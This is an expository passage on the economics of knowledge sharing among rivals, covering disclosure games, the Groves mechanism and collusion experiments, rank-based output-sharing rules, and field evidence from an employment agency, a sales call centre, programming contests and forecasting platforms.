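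Blume and Park show that sufficiently patient rivals can always reach the answer by disclosing information step by step, however long their lists are. The proof works backwards from the last step. The same reasoning destroys cooperation when two people know which round is their last, but here it supports sharing. The last disclosure is worth making even though nobody will return it, because the other rival's silence is informative. That makes the step before it worth taking, and so on back to the first.

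They also prove that the exchange has to be gradual. With these payoffs, nobody will show more than three quarters of their remaining names at once, because the risk of giving away the answer would be too high. Rivals who start with vaguer information therefore have to talk for longer, and may not share much in a meeting where each analyst speaks once.

This exchange doesn't work with fixed prizes. In a tournament that pays 180 to the winner and nothing to the loser, each analyst can expect 90 if neither finds the customer. Winning then adds 90 and losing takes away 90, far from the two-to-one ratio of gain to loss that the exchange requires. Finding the right customer has to be worth something to both analysts. If naming the right customer also earned each of them a bonus of 20, they would trade names at any prize spread below 120.

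The argument also requires that the rivals can prove what they disclose. Without proof, when each has three names, Ada could begin by naming a customer she had already ruled out. She would risk nothing, and Boris would show her two real names in return. Blume and Park find that unproven claims can be honest only in the last step, when both are down to two names. Exchange also fails if the rivals can show only the names they have eliminated. Ada would then have no reason to make the last disclosure, because Boris's silence after it would tell her nothing about her own list.

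Small doubts about whether the two lists together contain a single answer do no harm. But if the lists may well share two names and a mistake would be ruinous, the rivals never find the answer, because nobody dares to act on a match. The theory also doesn't cover a single fact like the debt, which Ada either tells Boris or doesn't.

### Helping one rival against another

With three or more contestants, sharing knowledge with one can hurt another. Kwiatkowski (2010), in *Non-cooperative incentives to share knowledge in competitive environments*, studies a contest in which two people compete for a place in a final against a third. Better knowledge makes effort easier, and a contestant's chance of winning a match equals their share of the total effort in that match.

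Suppose Ada and Boris compete for the right to face Clara for a promotion worth 100. Ada and Clara are equally good, but the same effort costs Boris four times as much. He has a 4% chance of beating Ada, and Clara's expected gain is 26.5 after the cost of her effort. If Clara teaches Boris enough to halve his costs, his chance of reaching the final rises to 18%. Her expected gain rises to 28.5, because she is more likely to face Boris, who is still weaker than Ada. If she taught him everything she knows, he would be as hard to beat as Ada, and Clara's expected gain would fall to 25.

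She therefore teaches him only part of what she knows. Kwiatkowski finds a second motive for teaching. Ada may want to teach Clara because that makes the final tougher, so winning the first match is worth less to Boris and he tries less hard.

This kind of sharing does little to help an employer who wants to promote the best person. Clara helps Boris because he is worse than Ada. This motive is absent in a contest between two people, and it gives nobody a reason to teach an equally strong rival they are about to face.

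### Telling the person who decides

Rivals may tell their manager a good deal even when they tell each other nothing. Suppose Ada wants the bank to lend to the shipping company and Boris wants it to lend to a competitor. The shipping company's loan contract is equally likely to show a large debt or no debt. Anyone who has read the contract can prove what it says, and each analyst has an independent 50% chance of having read it.

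If Ada alone reports to the manager, she shows the contract only when it helps her case, so the manager sees it a quarter of the time. If her rival Boris also reports, he shows the contract when there is a debt, and the manager sees it half the time. If both analysts wanted the right decision, they would show it whenever either had read it, which is three quarters of the time.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined when competition of this kind brings out all the relevant facts. A sophisticated manager who knows which facts exist and what each adviser wants may not need competition, because she can treat silence as bad news. Any adviser with better than the worst news then has a reason to speak. If the manager is naive or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough, but it can make up for her weaknesses when the advisers' interests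 are sufficiently opposed, because a fact that hurts one side helps the other.

Ada's silence gives her away only if the manager is sure she has the evidence, as with proof of a project's productivity. When the manager doesn't know whether Ada has read the contract, silence from Ada alone raises the manager's estimate of the chance of a debt only from one half to two thirds, so Ada gains by keeping quiet. Opposing interests help only if the person who gains from revealing a fact also knows it, so Boris can't report the debt when only Ada knows about it.

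Rival advisers may also look harder for facts. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argue in *Advocates* that an investigator whose pay depends on the decision has little reason to research both sides, because evidence for one cancels evidence for the other and leaves the status quo in place. Two investigators, each paid to argue one side, don't have this problem. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) study whether more competition between persuaders brings out more information, and find full disclosure when two persuaders have completely opposed interests.

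Although Ada has a reason to tell the manager what she has found, she still has no reason to tell Boris. She also has some reason to tell the manager as late as possible, so that Boris has no time to prepare an answer. The bank still gets its accurate valuation if the manager can combine the two analysts' facts herself, but Friday's meeting is too late if Boris needs Ada's fact for his own work on Monday.

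## Pay rules that make truthful sharing the best choice

An employer that wants honest reporting can look for a pay rule that makes honesty each member's best choice. Economists call this mechanism design. A mechanism specifies who reports what, how the organisation uses the reports and how much each person is paid. According to the revelation principle, for any mechanism under which people shade the truth, there is another that achieves the same result by asking them directly and making honesty their best choice. Designers therefore need to consider only rules under which honesty is best. It may be best whatever the others do (a dominant strategy) or only if the others are honest too (a Nash equilibrium).

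### The Groves scheme

Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, studied a firm in which several managers each run a separate division and know something about it that the firm's head does not. The managers send messages to the head, who then makes a decision that affects them all, such as how to divide a scarce resource. A manager who cares only about their own division's profit may lie to get more of the resource.

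Suppose Ada and Boris each run a research desk at a bank, which has ten assistants to divide between them. A desk with x assistants earns θx − x²/2, where θ is the desk's productivity, so each extra assistant adds less than the last. Only Ada knows that her θ is 12, and only Boris knows that his is 10. The bank asks for both figures and divides the assistants to maximize total profit, assuming the reports are true. Ada therefore gets five assistants plus half the amount by which her reported θ exceeds Boris's.

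If both are honest, Ada gets six assistants and her desk earns 54, and Boris gets four and his desk earns 32, for a total of 86. If Ada claims a productivity of 14, she gets seven assistants and her desk earns 59.5. Boris's desk earns 25.5, and the total falls to 85. If the bank paid each manager their own desk's profit, Ada would gain 5.5 by lying.

Under the Groves scheme, the bank pays Ada her desk's actual profit plus the profit Boris's desk should make according to his report, minus a fee that her report cannot affect. The table gives her pay before the fee.

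| | Boris reports 8 | Boris reports 10 | Boris reports 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada reports 10 | 78 | 85 | 94 |
| Ada reports 12 (the truth) | 79 | 86 | 95 |
| Ada reports 14 | 78 | 85 | 94 |

Telling the truth is best for Ada in every column. The bank maximises the sum of the two reported profits, while Ada's pay is the sum of her true profit and Boris's reported profit. If she reports truthfully, the two sums are equal, so the bank makes the decision she would have chosen. This holds whether or not Boris is honest, so truth is a dominant strategy. Holmstrom (1979) proved that, in a wide range of settings, the Groves scheme is the only one with this property.

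The bank needs the fee because it would otherwise pay each manager 86 out of a total profit of 86. It could, for example, charge Ada what Boris's desk would have earned with all ten assistants, which is 50. She then keeps 36, which is the 54 her own desk earns minus the 18 that Boris's desk loses because she has six of the assistants. Boris pays 70 and keeps 16. In effect, Ada pays 3 per assistant and Boris pays 4. Groves also interpreted the payments as prices and noted that they generally differ from one manager to another.

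### Honest with the bank but not with a colleague

In Groves's model, the managers talk only to the head, and none of them has information relevant to another's division. Colleagues like Ada and Boris do have information about each other's work, so the scheme can fail for them.

Suppose Ada knows a fact that would raise Boris's productivity from 10 to 12. If she tells him before he reports, the two desks' total profit rises from 86 to 95. With a fee fixed in advance, Ada's pay rises by the same 9, so she receives the fact's entire value to the bank. If the fee is instead what Boris's desk would earn with all ten assistants, her own report cannot change it, but telling Boris the fact raises it from 50 to 70. Her pay then falls from 36 to 25.

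Even with the fixed fee, she has a reason to lie to him. Suppose his productivity is 10 and she convinces him that it is 12. He reports 12 in good faith, and her pay again rises to 95, although the desks together earn only 85. The bank could remove this temptation by counting Boris's actual profit instead of his reported profit, but it would then be paying a shared reward.

### Budget, collusion and hidden effort

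The Groves scheme generally breaks budget balance. For the payments to add up to total profit, the two fees would also have to add up to total profit. But Ada's fee can depend only on Boris's report, and his only on hers, while total profit depends on how the two productivities combine. An extra point of productivity at Ada's desk is worth about 6 to the bank when Boris's productivity is 10 and about 7 when it is 8, because she then has more assistants. No pair of fees can therefore add up to total profit in every case. With the fees in the example, the bank keeps 34, which is possible if it has an outside owner but not if it is a partnership that divides everything it earns.

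Managers can also collude. If Ada and Boris each overstate their productivity by 2, the division of assistants stays the same, but Ada's pay before the fee rises from 86 to 94 and Boris's from 86 to 98. The bank pays 20 more for the same work. In theory the deal collapses, because each manager would earn more by breaking it. But if Ada told the truth while Boris lied, she would get 95, only 1 more than she gets by keeping to the deal.

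Scaling down the pay keeps honesty the best choice but weakens the incentive to work. Suppose an evening's work would add 10 to the profit of Ada's desk, and she would do it for anything more than 4. Under the full scheme she receives all 10 and does the work. If the bank scales everything down to a tenth, she would earn only 1 and wouldn't do it. To keep her working, the bank would have to use the full scheme and recover the money through large fixed fees, which might leave a manager with a poor desk owing money.

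*Asymmetric Information, Incentives and Intrafirm Resource Allocation* criticises much of the early literature for leaving out effort, which is usually the reason the problem exists. If managers do not care how many assistants they get, the head can simply ask them. A flat salary would make Ada indifferent. She has a reason to lie only because the bank pays her on profit, which is usually done to make her work. *The Groves Scheme, Profit Sharing and Moral Hazard* adds effort to the comparison. It starts from the finding that, without effort, telling the truth is a dominant strategy under the Groves scheme but only a Nash equilibrium under profit sharing.

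### How people behave under the Groves scheme

Waller and Bishop ran an early laboratory test of the Groves mechanism in 1990. According to Arnold, Ponick and Schenk-Mathes (2006), in *Groves Mechanism vs Profit Sharing for Corporate Budgeting*, participants told the truth in 48% of their reports, overstated in 33% and understated in 19%. The mechanism still produced more honesty than paying managers on their own division's profit. The understatements suggest confusion, since participants gain nothing by understating, even when a pair colludes.

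Arnold and colleagues ran their own test with 198 students and employees at a German university. Participants played division managers, and a computer played headquarters. After 12 practice rounds against the computer, each person played ten rounds with the same anonymous partner. In each round, each manager learned their own productivity, one of eight levels from 1.4 to 2.1, and reported a productivity figure. The computer then divided 120 units of a resource between them. Some pairs used the Groves scheme, in which each manager received 10% of their own actual profit plus 10% of the partner's reported profit, with no fee. Other pairs had a shared reward, in which each manager received 10% of the pair's total actual profit.

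Under the Groves scheme, 44% of reports were truthful when partners could not talk, close to Waller and Bishop's figure. When partners could chat online before reporting, the share fell to 21.5%, and the average overstatement more than tripled. Nearly all the pairs used the chat, and participants kept more than 95% of their agreements to lie. This did not change in the last rounds, when a partner could no longer retaliate.

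Small stakes probably helped the managers keep their deal. If both had a productivity of 1.8, honest reports earned them 8.4 points each, and claims of 2.1 by both earned them 10.2 each. A manager who broke the deal and told the truth got 10.8. Seven points were worth €1, so keeping the promise cost about 9 cents. Theoretical work on collusion, such as Green and Laffont (1979), assumes that colluders can enforce their agreements and compensate each other, but these participants could do neither.

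Confusion also contributed to the lying. When Arnold and colleagues later asked participants for the best reply to a partner's report, 63% of those without chat correctly chose honesty, compared with 50% of those with it. The researchers then added a 10% chance per round of an audit that took away all of a liar's points for that round. The audits made reports more truthful and cut the average overstatement to slightly above the level without chat. Even so, participants kept more than 94% of their agreements to lie.

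Chatting had the opposite effect under the shared reward. Managers paid on total actual profit gain nothing from inflating their figures, but any inflation has to be equal or the computer will divide the resource badly. Pairs coordinated successfully in 30% of cases without chat and 75% with it. Headquarters lost significantly less to lies and poor coordination under the shared reward with chat than under any version of the Groves scheme.

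The experiment favoured the shared reward in one respect. Participants did not have to exert effort, so a manager who received a tenth of the total profit could not free ride. But in most teams, the employer needs a rule that gets both honest reports and hard work.

### Dividing output by a ranking of effort

Alex Gershkov, Jianpei Li and Paul Schweinzer set out such a rule in *How to share it out*. It avoids Holmstrom's result by using a ranking of the members by effort, and this ranking may be quite unreliable.

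One example is a medical team in which the doctor examines the patient and knows more than the nurses about how hard the case is. The doctor could misstate the diagnosis, put little effort into the procedure, and then blame the result on the patient's condition. A pay rule has to prevent the misleading report and the low effort together, since each can hide the other.

Under this rule, the informed member, called the leader, first announces how productive the team's work will be. Everyone then privately chooses how hard to work. Finally, the team sees its output and the ranking, and divides the output based on the leader's announcement, how much the team produced and who ranked first.

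In the simplest version, output y is the productivity α times the members' total effort, and effort e costs e²/2, so the efficient effort for each member is α. Member i ranks first with probability

eᵢʳ / (e₁ʳ + … + eₙʳ),

where r measures the ranking's precision. With two members and r = 2, someone who works twice as hard as a colleague ranks first 80% of the time. If the leader has announced α̂, the winner's share of output in a team of n is

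1/n − 1/(nr) + nα̂²/(ry),

and the others split the rest equally.

Now let Ada lead a team of two with a precision of 2. The winner then receives a quarter of the output plus the square of Ada's announced figure, and the loser receives the rest. Suppose the true productivity is 10. The table shows what happens if she announces 8, 10 or 12 and Boris believes her.

| Ada announces | Effort of each | Output | Winner's pay | Loser's pay | Ada's expected gain |
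|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 160 | 104 | 56 | 48 |
| 10 (the truth) | 10 | 200 | 150 | 50 | 50 |
| 12 | 12 | 240 | 204 | 36 | 48 |

If Ada tells the truth, both put in effort of 10 and the winner gets 75% of the output. Each is equally likely to win, so each expects half of 200, minus an effort cost of 50, for a gain of 50. Their combined gain of 100 is the most the pair could earn. Announcing 12 raised Ada's gain from 37.5 to 42.5 under equal shares, but under this rule it lowers her gain by 2.

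### Why this prize for rank supports honesty

Under equal shares, Ada could exaggerate and carry on working as before. The new rule makes her work as hard as she has told Boris to work. One more unit of effort adds 10 to output, and she expects to receive half of that, or 5. When both work 10, the extra unit also raises her chance of winning by five percentage points, which is worth another 5 because the prize spread is 100. Her total benefit from the extra unit is therefore 10, which equals its cost to her.

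Suppose she has announced a productivity of 12. Boris works 12, and if she does too, the pair produces 240 instead of the 288 that a productivity of 12 would have yielded. Because of this shortfall, the rule widens the prize spread to 168. One more unit of effort now adds about 4.2 percentage points to her chance of winning, which is worth 7. Her total benefit from that unit is 5 + 7 = 12, so she does best to work 12. If she worked only 10, she would win 41% of the time and expect a gain of about 44.

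Whatever Ada announces, then, she ends up working as hard as Boris, wins half the time and receives half of the pair's total gain. She therefore wants that total to be as large as possible, which happens when they both base their effort on the true figure. Gershkov and colleagues note that their rule resembles the Groves scheme, which also gives each manager the same objective as the organisation. Their rule does this with shares of output instead of outside money.

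This difference also removes the gain from collusion that Arnold and colleagues observed. The payments always add up to the output, so Ada and Boris have no employer to overcharge. Agreeing on a false announcement cannot help them, because honest reporting and efficient effort already maximize their joint gain. In a larger team, some members could still collude against the others.

Gershkov and colleagues showed in earlier work that always giving the winner 75% produces efficient effort when everyone knows the productivity. But this fixed split gives Ada a reason to lie. If she announced 16 and Boris believed her, he would work 16, while she could reduce her own effort to about 9 and expect a gain of about 52 instead of 50. Under the rule that uses her announcement, claiming 16 would leave her with 32.

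The fixed split does work if Ada goes first and Boris can watch. He matches whatever effort he sees, so she wins half the time and chooses an effort of 10, which maximises the pair's total gain and gives each of them 50. In Hermalin's version of leading by example, with equal shares, the pair gained only 85.7 in total. Adding the ranking raises the total to the full 100 and needs no announcement.

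### Rival projects, noisy signals and several informed members

The same approach can help a team choose between projects. Suppose Ada and Boris each propose one, and each knows only their own project's productivity. Each reports a productivity figure, the team adopts the project with the higher figure, and the rule for dividing output uses that figure. Ada's project has a productivity of 8 and Boris's has 10. If both are honest, they adopt Boris's project and each gains 50. If Ada claims 11 to get hers adopted, both work 11 on a project with a productivity of 8, and she gains 27.5. If she cares only about money, she has no reason to push an inferior project. A member who wants credit for the winning idea might still exaggerate.

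In Blanes i Vidal and Möller's model, by contrast, partners hide evidence against their chosen project. Nobody ranks their efforts, so each partner can exploit the other's hard work.

The same rule applies when the leader is uncertain. Suppose Ada's best estimate of productivity is 10, but the true value is equally likely to turn out to be 8 or 12 once the work is done. If both work 10, the winner gets 140 and the loser 20 when productivity is 8, and the winner gets 160 and the loser 80 when it is 12. The averages are 150 and 50, as before. The rule doesn't require anyone to judge whether a poor result came from a lie or from bad luck. A rule that treated every disappointing result as a lie would penalize honest leaders for bad luck.

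Finally, every member may hold part of the information. Suppose the team's productivity is the sum of two figures, Ada's 6 and Boris's 4. Each reports their own figure, and the rule uses the total. If Ada claims 8, the total becomes 12, both work 12 and she gains 48 instead of 50, just as when only she knew the team's productivity.

### Conditions on the team

The members need to be alike, or nearly so. If only one member has private information, though, the team can handle differences in the cost of effort by making the winner's share depend on who wins. With several informed members, the result depends on how their information affects production. No version of Gershkov and colleagues' approach works in their example of a two-member team where each member privately knows how productive their own effort is and output is the sum of the two contributions.

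Suppose Ada and Boris have both reported 10 and both worked 10, but output is 180 instead of 200. Ada's true productivity may be 8, or Boris's may be. To keep Ada working at the level she promised, the prize has to make up for whatever her own effort fails to bring in. When members share a common productivity, that amount can be calculated from the shortfall in output, but here it cannot. This limit is serious because people often know more about their own ability than about the prospects of the whole project.

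Members must also be indifferent to risk. In equilibrium Ada and Boris work equally hard, so luck alone decides which of them gets 150 and which gets 50. People who dislike such gambles would want extra pay to accept them, and a team that divides all its output has nothing left to pay it with.

The person who writes the rule must know how effort turns into output, how burdensome effort is and how precise the ranking is. The loss from a mistake can be small. Suppose the team builds its rule for a precision of 2, but the true precision is 1. If Ada honestly announces 10, each works about 8.4, and the pair gains about 97.5 instead of 100. But the prize no longer matches what she has told Boris to do, so honesty is no longer guaranteed to be her best choice.

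A less precise ranking requires a more unequal split, because effort then has less effect on the chance of winning. For two members who tell the truth, the shares are these:

| Precision of the ranking (r) | Winner's share | Loser's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 150% | −50% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 25% |

If the ranking's precision is below 1, the loser has to pay the winner. A team whose members cannot afford this, or whose contracts forbid it, can use the rule only if its ranking is precise enough. Even a precise ranking guarantees positive pay only when the leader is honest. If Ada announced 16, the loser would owe 16, and the risk of such a loss is part of what deters her from lying.

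The proof that these efforts are an equilibrium also covers only some cases. For example, it covers teams whose costs and ranking are like Ada and Boris's if the highest possible productivity is at most n times the lowest. Without such a bound, a leader who knew productivity was very high could announce a very low figure and then work hard to secure the winner's share.

### What the ranking has to measure

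The ranking also works if it only separates the top half of the team from the bottom half. Some members can go unranked if the leader is among them. Each unranked member then receives the full value of a little extra effort, and the ranked members share what is left, which is the role Holmstrom gave to an outside owner. But if the leader is ranked, she gains by exaggerating, because the unranked members bear most of the loss when output falls short.

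Even an accurate measure of the team's total effort is no use, because it cannot distinguish Ada's extra work from Boris's and so cannot be used to reward one at the other's expense. The ranking must also be verifiable, meaning that the members accept it as a basis for dividing money and cannot dispute it afterwards.

When colleagues might share information, the most important requirement is that the ranking measures effort, not output. Suppose Ada and Boris both know that productivity is 10, both work 10 and split their output 75% to 25%. Each contributes 100. Ada also knows a fact that would raise Boris's contribution to 110 without extra work from him. The table shows how telling him changes her expected pay under three rules. The rankings by output use the same formula as before, with output in place of effort.

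| Pay rule | Ada's chance of winning if she tells him | Change in her expected pay |
|---|---|---|
| 75% and 25% of joint output, ranked by effort | 50% | +5 |
| 75% and 25% of joint output, ranked by output | 45% | About 0 |
| Fixed prizes of 150 and 50, ranked by output | 45% | −4.8 |

When the ranking measures effort, Boris's better result does not raise his rank, and Ada receives half of the improvement. When the ranking measures output, her lower chance of winning almost exactly offsets her share of the improvement. The same conflict arises when a firm mixes rank and team bonuses under budget balance. Ranking effort avoids this conflict because the team can reward Ada's work without penalising her for improving Boris's.

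Gershkov and colleagues show that the team can rank members by how much each adds to output without discouraging truthful sharing, as long as the leader's information affects everyone's contribution in the same way. If a project turns out to be 20% more productive, both members' contributions rise by 20% and their chances of winning stay the same. News about the shipping industry's general prospects might affect two equally hard-working analysts in this way, but news of the March debt would not if only Boris's report needed it.

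Effort is hard to measure separately from results in the kind of work where private information matters most. The bank could count hours or look at how many sources each analyst checked, but analysts can pad both. It could ask colleagues to rank each other, but then Ada would have a reason to rank Boris low. If a supervisor judges effort partly by the quality of the finished valuation, telling Boris about the debt will make him look more diligent, so Ada will again be better off keeping it to herself.

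## Evidence from workplaces and open contests

In *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (1955), the sociologist Peter Blau described a state employment agency where interviewers matched job seekers to vacancies that employers phoned in. Interviewers were supposed to share each vacancy with all their colleagues, but supervisors compared how many people each interviewer had placed. Some interviewers therefore kept vacancies to themselves until they had a client of their own to send.

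Blau compared two sections of the agency. In the more competitive one, the supervisor relied heavily on the placement records, and the interviewers who hoarded the most vacancies placed the most people. In the other, the supervisor gave the records less weight, the interviewers shared more, and the section filled a larger proportion of its vacancies.

Blau saw people withhold information in their jobs, with no experimenter suggesting that they compete. But he compared only two sections, and besides having a different supervisor, interviewers in the cooperative section had more secure jobs and more professional training in common. Either difference could have made them more willing to share, so the comparison cannot show how much of the hoarding came from the records.

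### Surveys of rival units and scientists

Later researchers surveyed far more people, but mostly measured competition by asking respondents about it. *The Effects of Competition and Scarcity on Interpersonal Communication in Organizations* reviews their results, which conflict. In some surveys, people who report more competition also report hiding more knowledge, and in others they don't. Competition is associated with less sharing of knowledge but more seeking of it. The causation could also run the other way, because people may call their workplace competitive when their colleagues refuse to help them.

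Of the surveys in that review, only Tsai's (2002) measured competition objectively. Tsai studied a large company whose units competed for customers and for internal resources, and found that competing units sought more knowledge from each other. Informal contact was associated with more sharing between units that competed for customers, but not between units that competed for internal resources, possibly because a company's internal budget is fixed, like a tournament prize, while two units that sell to the same customers can both gain at the expense of outside firms. Units in the same market also have more to learn from each other, so they might have sought more knowledge even if competition had no effect.

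Scientists race for the credit of publishing first, so sharing a result can help a rival win. Haas and Park (2010) studied withholding among academic life scientists, whose profession expects openness. According to Berg and colleagues, this work considers the influence of peers as well as incentives. Peer influence is hard to establish with a survey, because a secretive department may teach newcomers to withhold or attract people who would have withheld anyway.

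Some researchers have used email records, which don't depend on what people say about themselves. As Enron collapsed, for example, its employees wrote more to colleagues they trusted. But none of the email studies in the review reports how the employees were paid, so these studies cannot connect such changes to tournament pay.

### Paying partners or getting them to talk

Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues (2020), in *Workplace Knowledge Flows*, avoided these problems by randomly assigning incentives and meetings in a company whose salespeople sold television, phone and internet packages to customers who phoned in. Calls went to salespeople at random within each division, so nobody had better customers on average. Even so, a seller at the 75th percentile brought in about 48% more revenue per call than one at the 25th. When asked why the best sellers succeeded, their colleagues mostly named skills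 that people can teach each other, such as working out what a customer needs.

The sellers' normal pay already included a weak tournament. On top of an hourly wage, they earned a commission averaging $218 a week, at a rate that depended partly on which fifth of the sales floor they ranked in. Helping a colleague could lower a seller's rate only if it moved one of them into a different fifth. This was unlikely with hundreds of rivals, and the loss would be less than 10% of take-home pay.

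For four weeks in 2017, the researchers gave each of 653 sellers in two offices a randomly chosen partner and published each pair's results. They randomly divided the sellers' 52 managers and their teams into four groups. In one group, they did nothing more. In the second, partners filled in a worksheet about their recent calls, asked each other for advice and wrote down the advice. Those who handed in the worksheet got a free lunch, where they could keep talking.

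Pairs in the third group competed for a bonus. Each week, the organisers randomly put pairs into sets of three, and the pair in each set whose revenue per call had risen the most won prizes worth about $50 per person. The bonus combined a shared reward within pairs with a tournament between them. The fourth group had both the meetings and the bonus. A further 83 sellers in an office 600 miles away did not know about the experiment.

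| Group | Revenue per call during the four weeks | Revenue per call over the next 20 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Partners only | No change | No change |
| Meetings | 24% higher | About 18% to 21% higher |
| Pair bonus | 13% higher | No clear difference |
| Both | About the same gain as with meetings alone | About 18% to 21% higher |

The journal version, by Saouma, Stanton and colleagues (2020), describes the gain from meetings more cautiously, as over 15%.

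Sellers can keep using a better sales method after the prizes stop, but their extra effort may end with the prizes. The researchers therefore conclude that the pair bonus made people work harder and that people learned from the meetings. Other evidence supports this. In the two groups that held meetings, low performers gained an additional $17 to $22 per call if their partner was a high performer. Average revenue before the experiment was about $61 per call. In the group with only the bonus, the partner's ability made no significant difference.

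On the worksheets, sellers recorded 390 recommendations from their partners. The researchers classed 310 of them as useful knowledge, such as quoting a price that includes add-ons instead of listing each item. Teaching others did not hurt the high performers, whose own sales held steady when they had a weaker partner.

Before the experiment, most sellers could have asked for this advice but hadn't. Of those surveyed, 93% could name three of the top sellers in their division and office, so they knew whom to ask. Sellers who already worked in the same team as their partner gained as much as the others, so unfamiliarity does not explain why they hadn't asked. Interviews suggested that people were too embarrassed or intimidated to ask. One woman said that she would never "have had the courage" to approach the skilled colleague who became her partner.

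In the models of sharing, Ada decides whether to tell Boris something. At the call centre, Boris did not ask, and Ada may not have known that he needed help. If asking costs him *a*, the two will talk only if his gain from her advice exceeds *a* and her gain from giving it exceeds *k*, the cost of telling him. A shared reward mainly raises her gain. The meetings lowered *a*, because sellers whose employer tells them to ask for advice don't have to admit to needing it.

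The bonus was small, which helps explain why it did not get sellers talking. Sellers valued the prizes at about $40, and a typical pair had a one-in-three chance of winning. Even if talking had guaranteed a win, it would have raised each seller's expected winnings by only about $27 a week. Sandvik and colleagues estimate that sellers were already losing $35 to $43 a week in commission by not learning from each other. If that loss was not enough to make them ask each other for advice, another $27 might not have been either.

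A larger or permanent bonus might have worked. The experiment also did not compare a tournament with a shared reward, because everyone stayed on the same weakly competitive commission, so it doesn't contradict the laboratory finding that people share less in a tournament. If there had been a large prize for rank, the best sellers might have given their partners poor advice or none. The result applies most directly to workplaces where colleagues are willing to help but nobody wants to ask.

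Turnover is high in call centres, but the lasting gain does not seem to have come from weaker sellers leaving. The estimates were similar for the 388 sellers who stayed until at least week 19, and people in the groups with meetings were no more likely to leave. The firm later used the same procedure to pair new recruits with experienced sellers.

### Making contestants show their work

A contest organiser can also make disclosure compulsory. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, tested this on TopCoder, a website that runs programming contests. They randomly divided the 733 people who signed up into three groups of similar skill and gave them two weeks to write a program that could annotate genetic sequences quickly and accurately.

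In one group, all code stayed private until the end. In another, members could read each submission immediately. The third group kept its code private for the first week and then opened it. Everyone could see the scores and rankings throughout.

The prizes also differed. In the private group, the people who wrote the five best programs each week shared $1,000. In the open group, the winners got half of the money, and the other half went to the people whose earlier code the winners said they had used. Naming someone did not reduce a winner's own prize, so winners had no financial reason to hide whose work had helped them.

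| | Private | Private, then open | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

The open group, which shared its code, produced the best program with fewer people and less work. Nearly all its members read other people's code, looking at an average of 34 programs each. They reported working 10 hours and submitted about three programs each, compared with 14 hours and seven programs in the private group. A contestant who finds an improvement gets less from it if rivals can copy it the same day. People in the open group also converged on the approaches that were already doing well. This helped with a problem that rewards steady improvement, but it could do harm if the best solution required an approach nobody had tried.

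The contestants did not choose whether to share, so the experiment does not show how much rivals would disclose voluntarily. They could withhold a program by not submitting it, but then they would not learn its score. Boudreau and Lakhani note that some people in the open group may have delayed submissions to withhold their programs, which would make the drop in submissions a poor measure of the drop in effort.

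The researchers ran only one contest under each rule because they wanted large groups. Everyone in the open group could read the same leading program, so one unusually good early entry could have raised many scores. The group's 33 participants are therefore not 33 independent observations. The third group's results fall between those of the other two on every row of the table except the median, which makes it less likely that the differences are due to chance. The prizes may also explain some of the drop in participation, since first place paid $250 a week in the open group and $500 in the private one. Boudreau and Lakhani caution against assuming that open contests generally produce better results.

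### Forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, people estimate the probability of events such as election results, and the organisers compare their accuracy once the outcomes are known. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) argue in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that this comparison gives forecasters a reason to hide evidence and even to mislead each other.

Most forecasts on the platform Good Judgment Open had no comment attached. Sempere and Lawsen found that half of the ten highest-ranked forecasters on another platform, Metaculus, had commented on 6% or fewer of the questions they forecast, though one had commented on 60%. Another top-ten forecaster reported commenting less over time, especially in tournaments with prize money, after "realizing that it's better for me not to share."

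These figures fit the argument, but they don't show whether forecasters stay quiet for strategic reasons or because comments take time to write. The top forecasters may also be atypical. Sempere and Lawsen point out that people who share help those who don't, so secretive forecasters should gradually rise to the top even if nobody changes their behaviour. A better test would compare how often the same forecasters comment on questions with and without prize money, ideally with the platform assigning the prizes at random.

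Forecasters also reveal information when they don't explain their forecasts. On Good Judgment Open, others can see each person's probabilities, so a forecast of 100% from someone with a good record suggests that they know something. Rivals can copy the forecast without knowing the reason for it.

Sempere and Lawsen did not consider false information an urgent problem on forecasting platforms, but they describe a case from PredictIt, a betting market. In 2017, a supposed polling firm called Delphi Analytica published a poll showing the musician Kid Rock ahead of Debbie Stabenow, a US senator from Michigan. Before traders could check the poll, the price of a bet on Stabenow fell from 78 cents to as low as 63. It ended the day at 70. Anyone who knew the poll was fake could have profited by betting against Stabenow before it came out and closing the bet after the price fell. A political scientist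 who looked into the case thought the main motive was probably to fool journalists.

### How platforms could pay for sharing

As one remedy, Sempere and Lawsen suggest paying a group of forecasters for the accuracy of their joint forecast, which is a shared reward. Another is to pay each person for both their own accuracy and the accuracy of the crowd's combined forecast. Ada would then gain from improving other people's forecasts.

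The second rule works only if the organisers pay participants directly for their scores. If they use the scores to divide a fixed pot, a better crowd forecast raises everyone's score equally, so nobody's share grows. But with direct payment, the organisers cannot know in advance how much the tournament will cost. Holmstrom's remedy for free riding also gives up budget balance.

A small incentive to exaggerate also remains. Suppose Ada believes an event has a 60% chance, Boris has forecast 40%, and the crowd's forecast is the average of the two. If her own accuracy and the crowd's count equally, and both are measured by squared error, she does best to forecast 64%, which pulls the average closer to what she believes. In a crowd of a hundred where the others' forecasts average 40%, she would exaggerate by only about 0.2 percentage points. If she can persuade Boris with evidence, she has no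 need to exaggerate.

Metaculus switched its tournaments to a "peer score" in March 2024, according to its *Scores FAQ*. A forecaster's score on a question is 100 times the average difference between their log score and everyone else's. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Metaculus divides prize money in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total, and people with negative totals get nothing. With enough questions, this gives forecasters good reason to report the probabilities they believe.

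Peer scoring does not give forecasters a reason to share evidence, because the peer scores on each question add up to zero. Suppose 31 people forecast an event that does happen, and Ada's evidence would move Boris's forecast from 60% to 80%. If she tells him, his score rises by about 29 points and hers falls by about 1. If she posts the evidence publicly and all 30 rivals make the same change, her score falls by about 29. As in a tournament with many contestants, sharing evidence with every rival hurts the sharer far more than sharing it with one.

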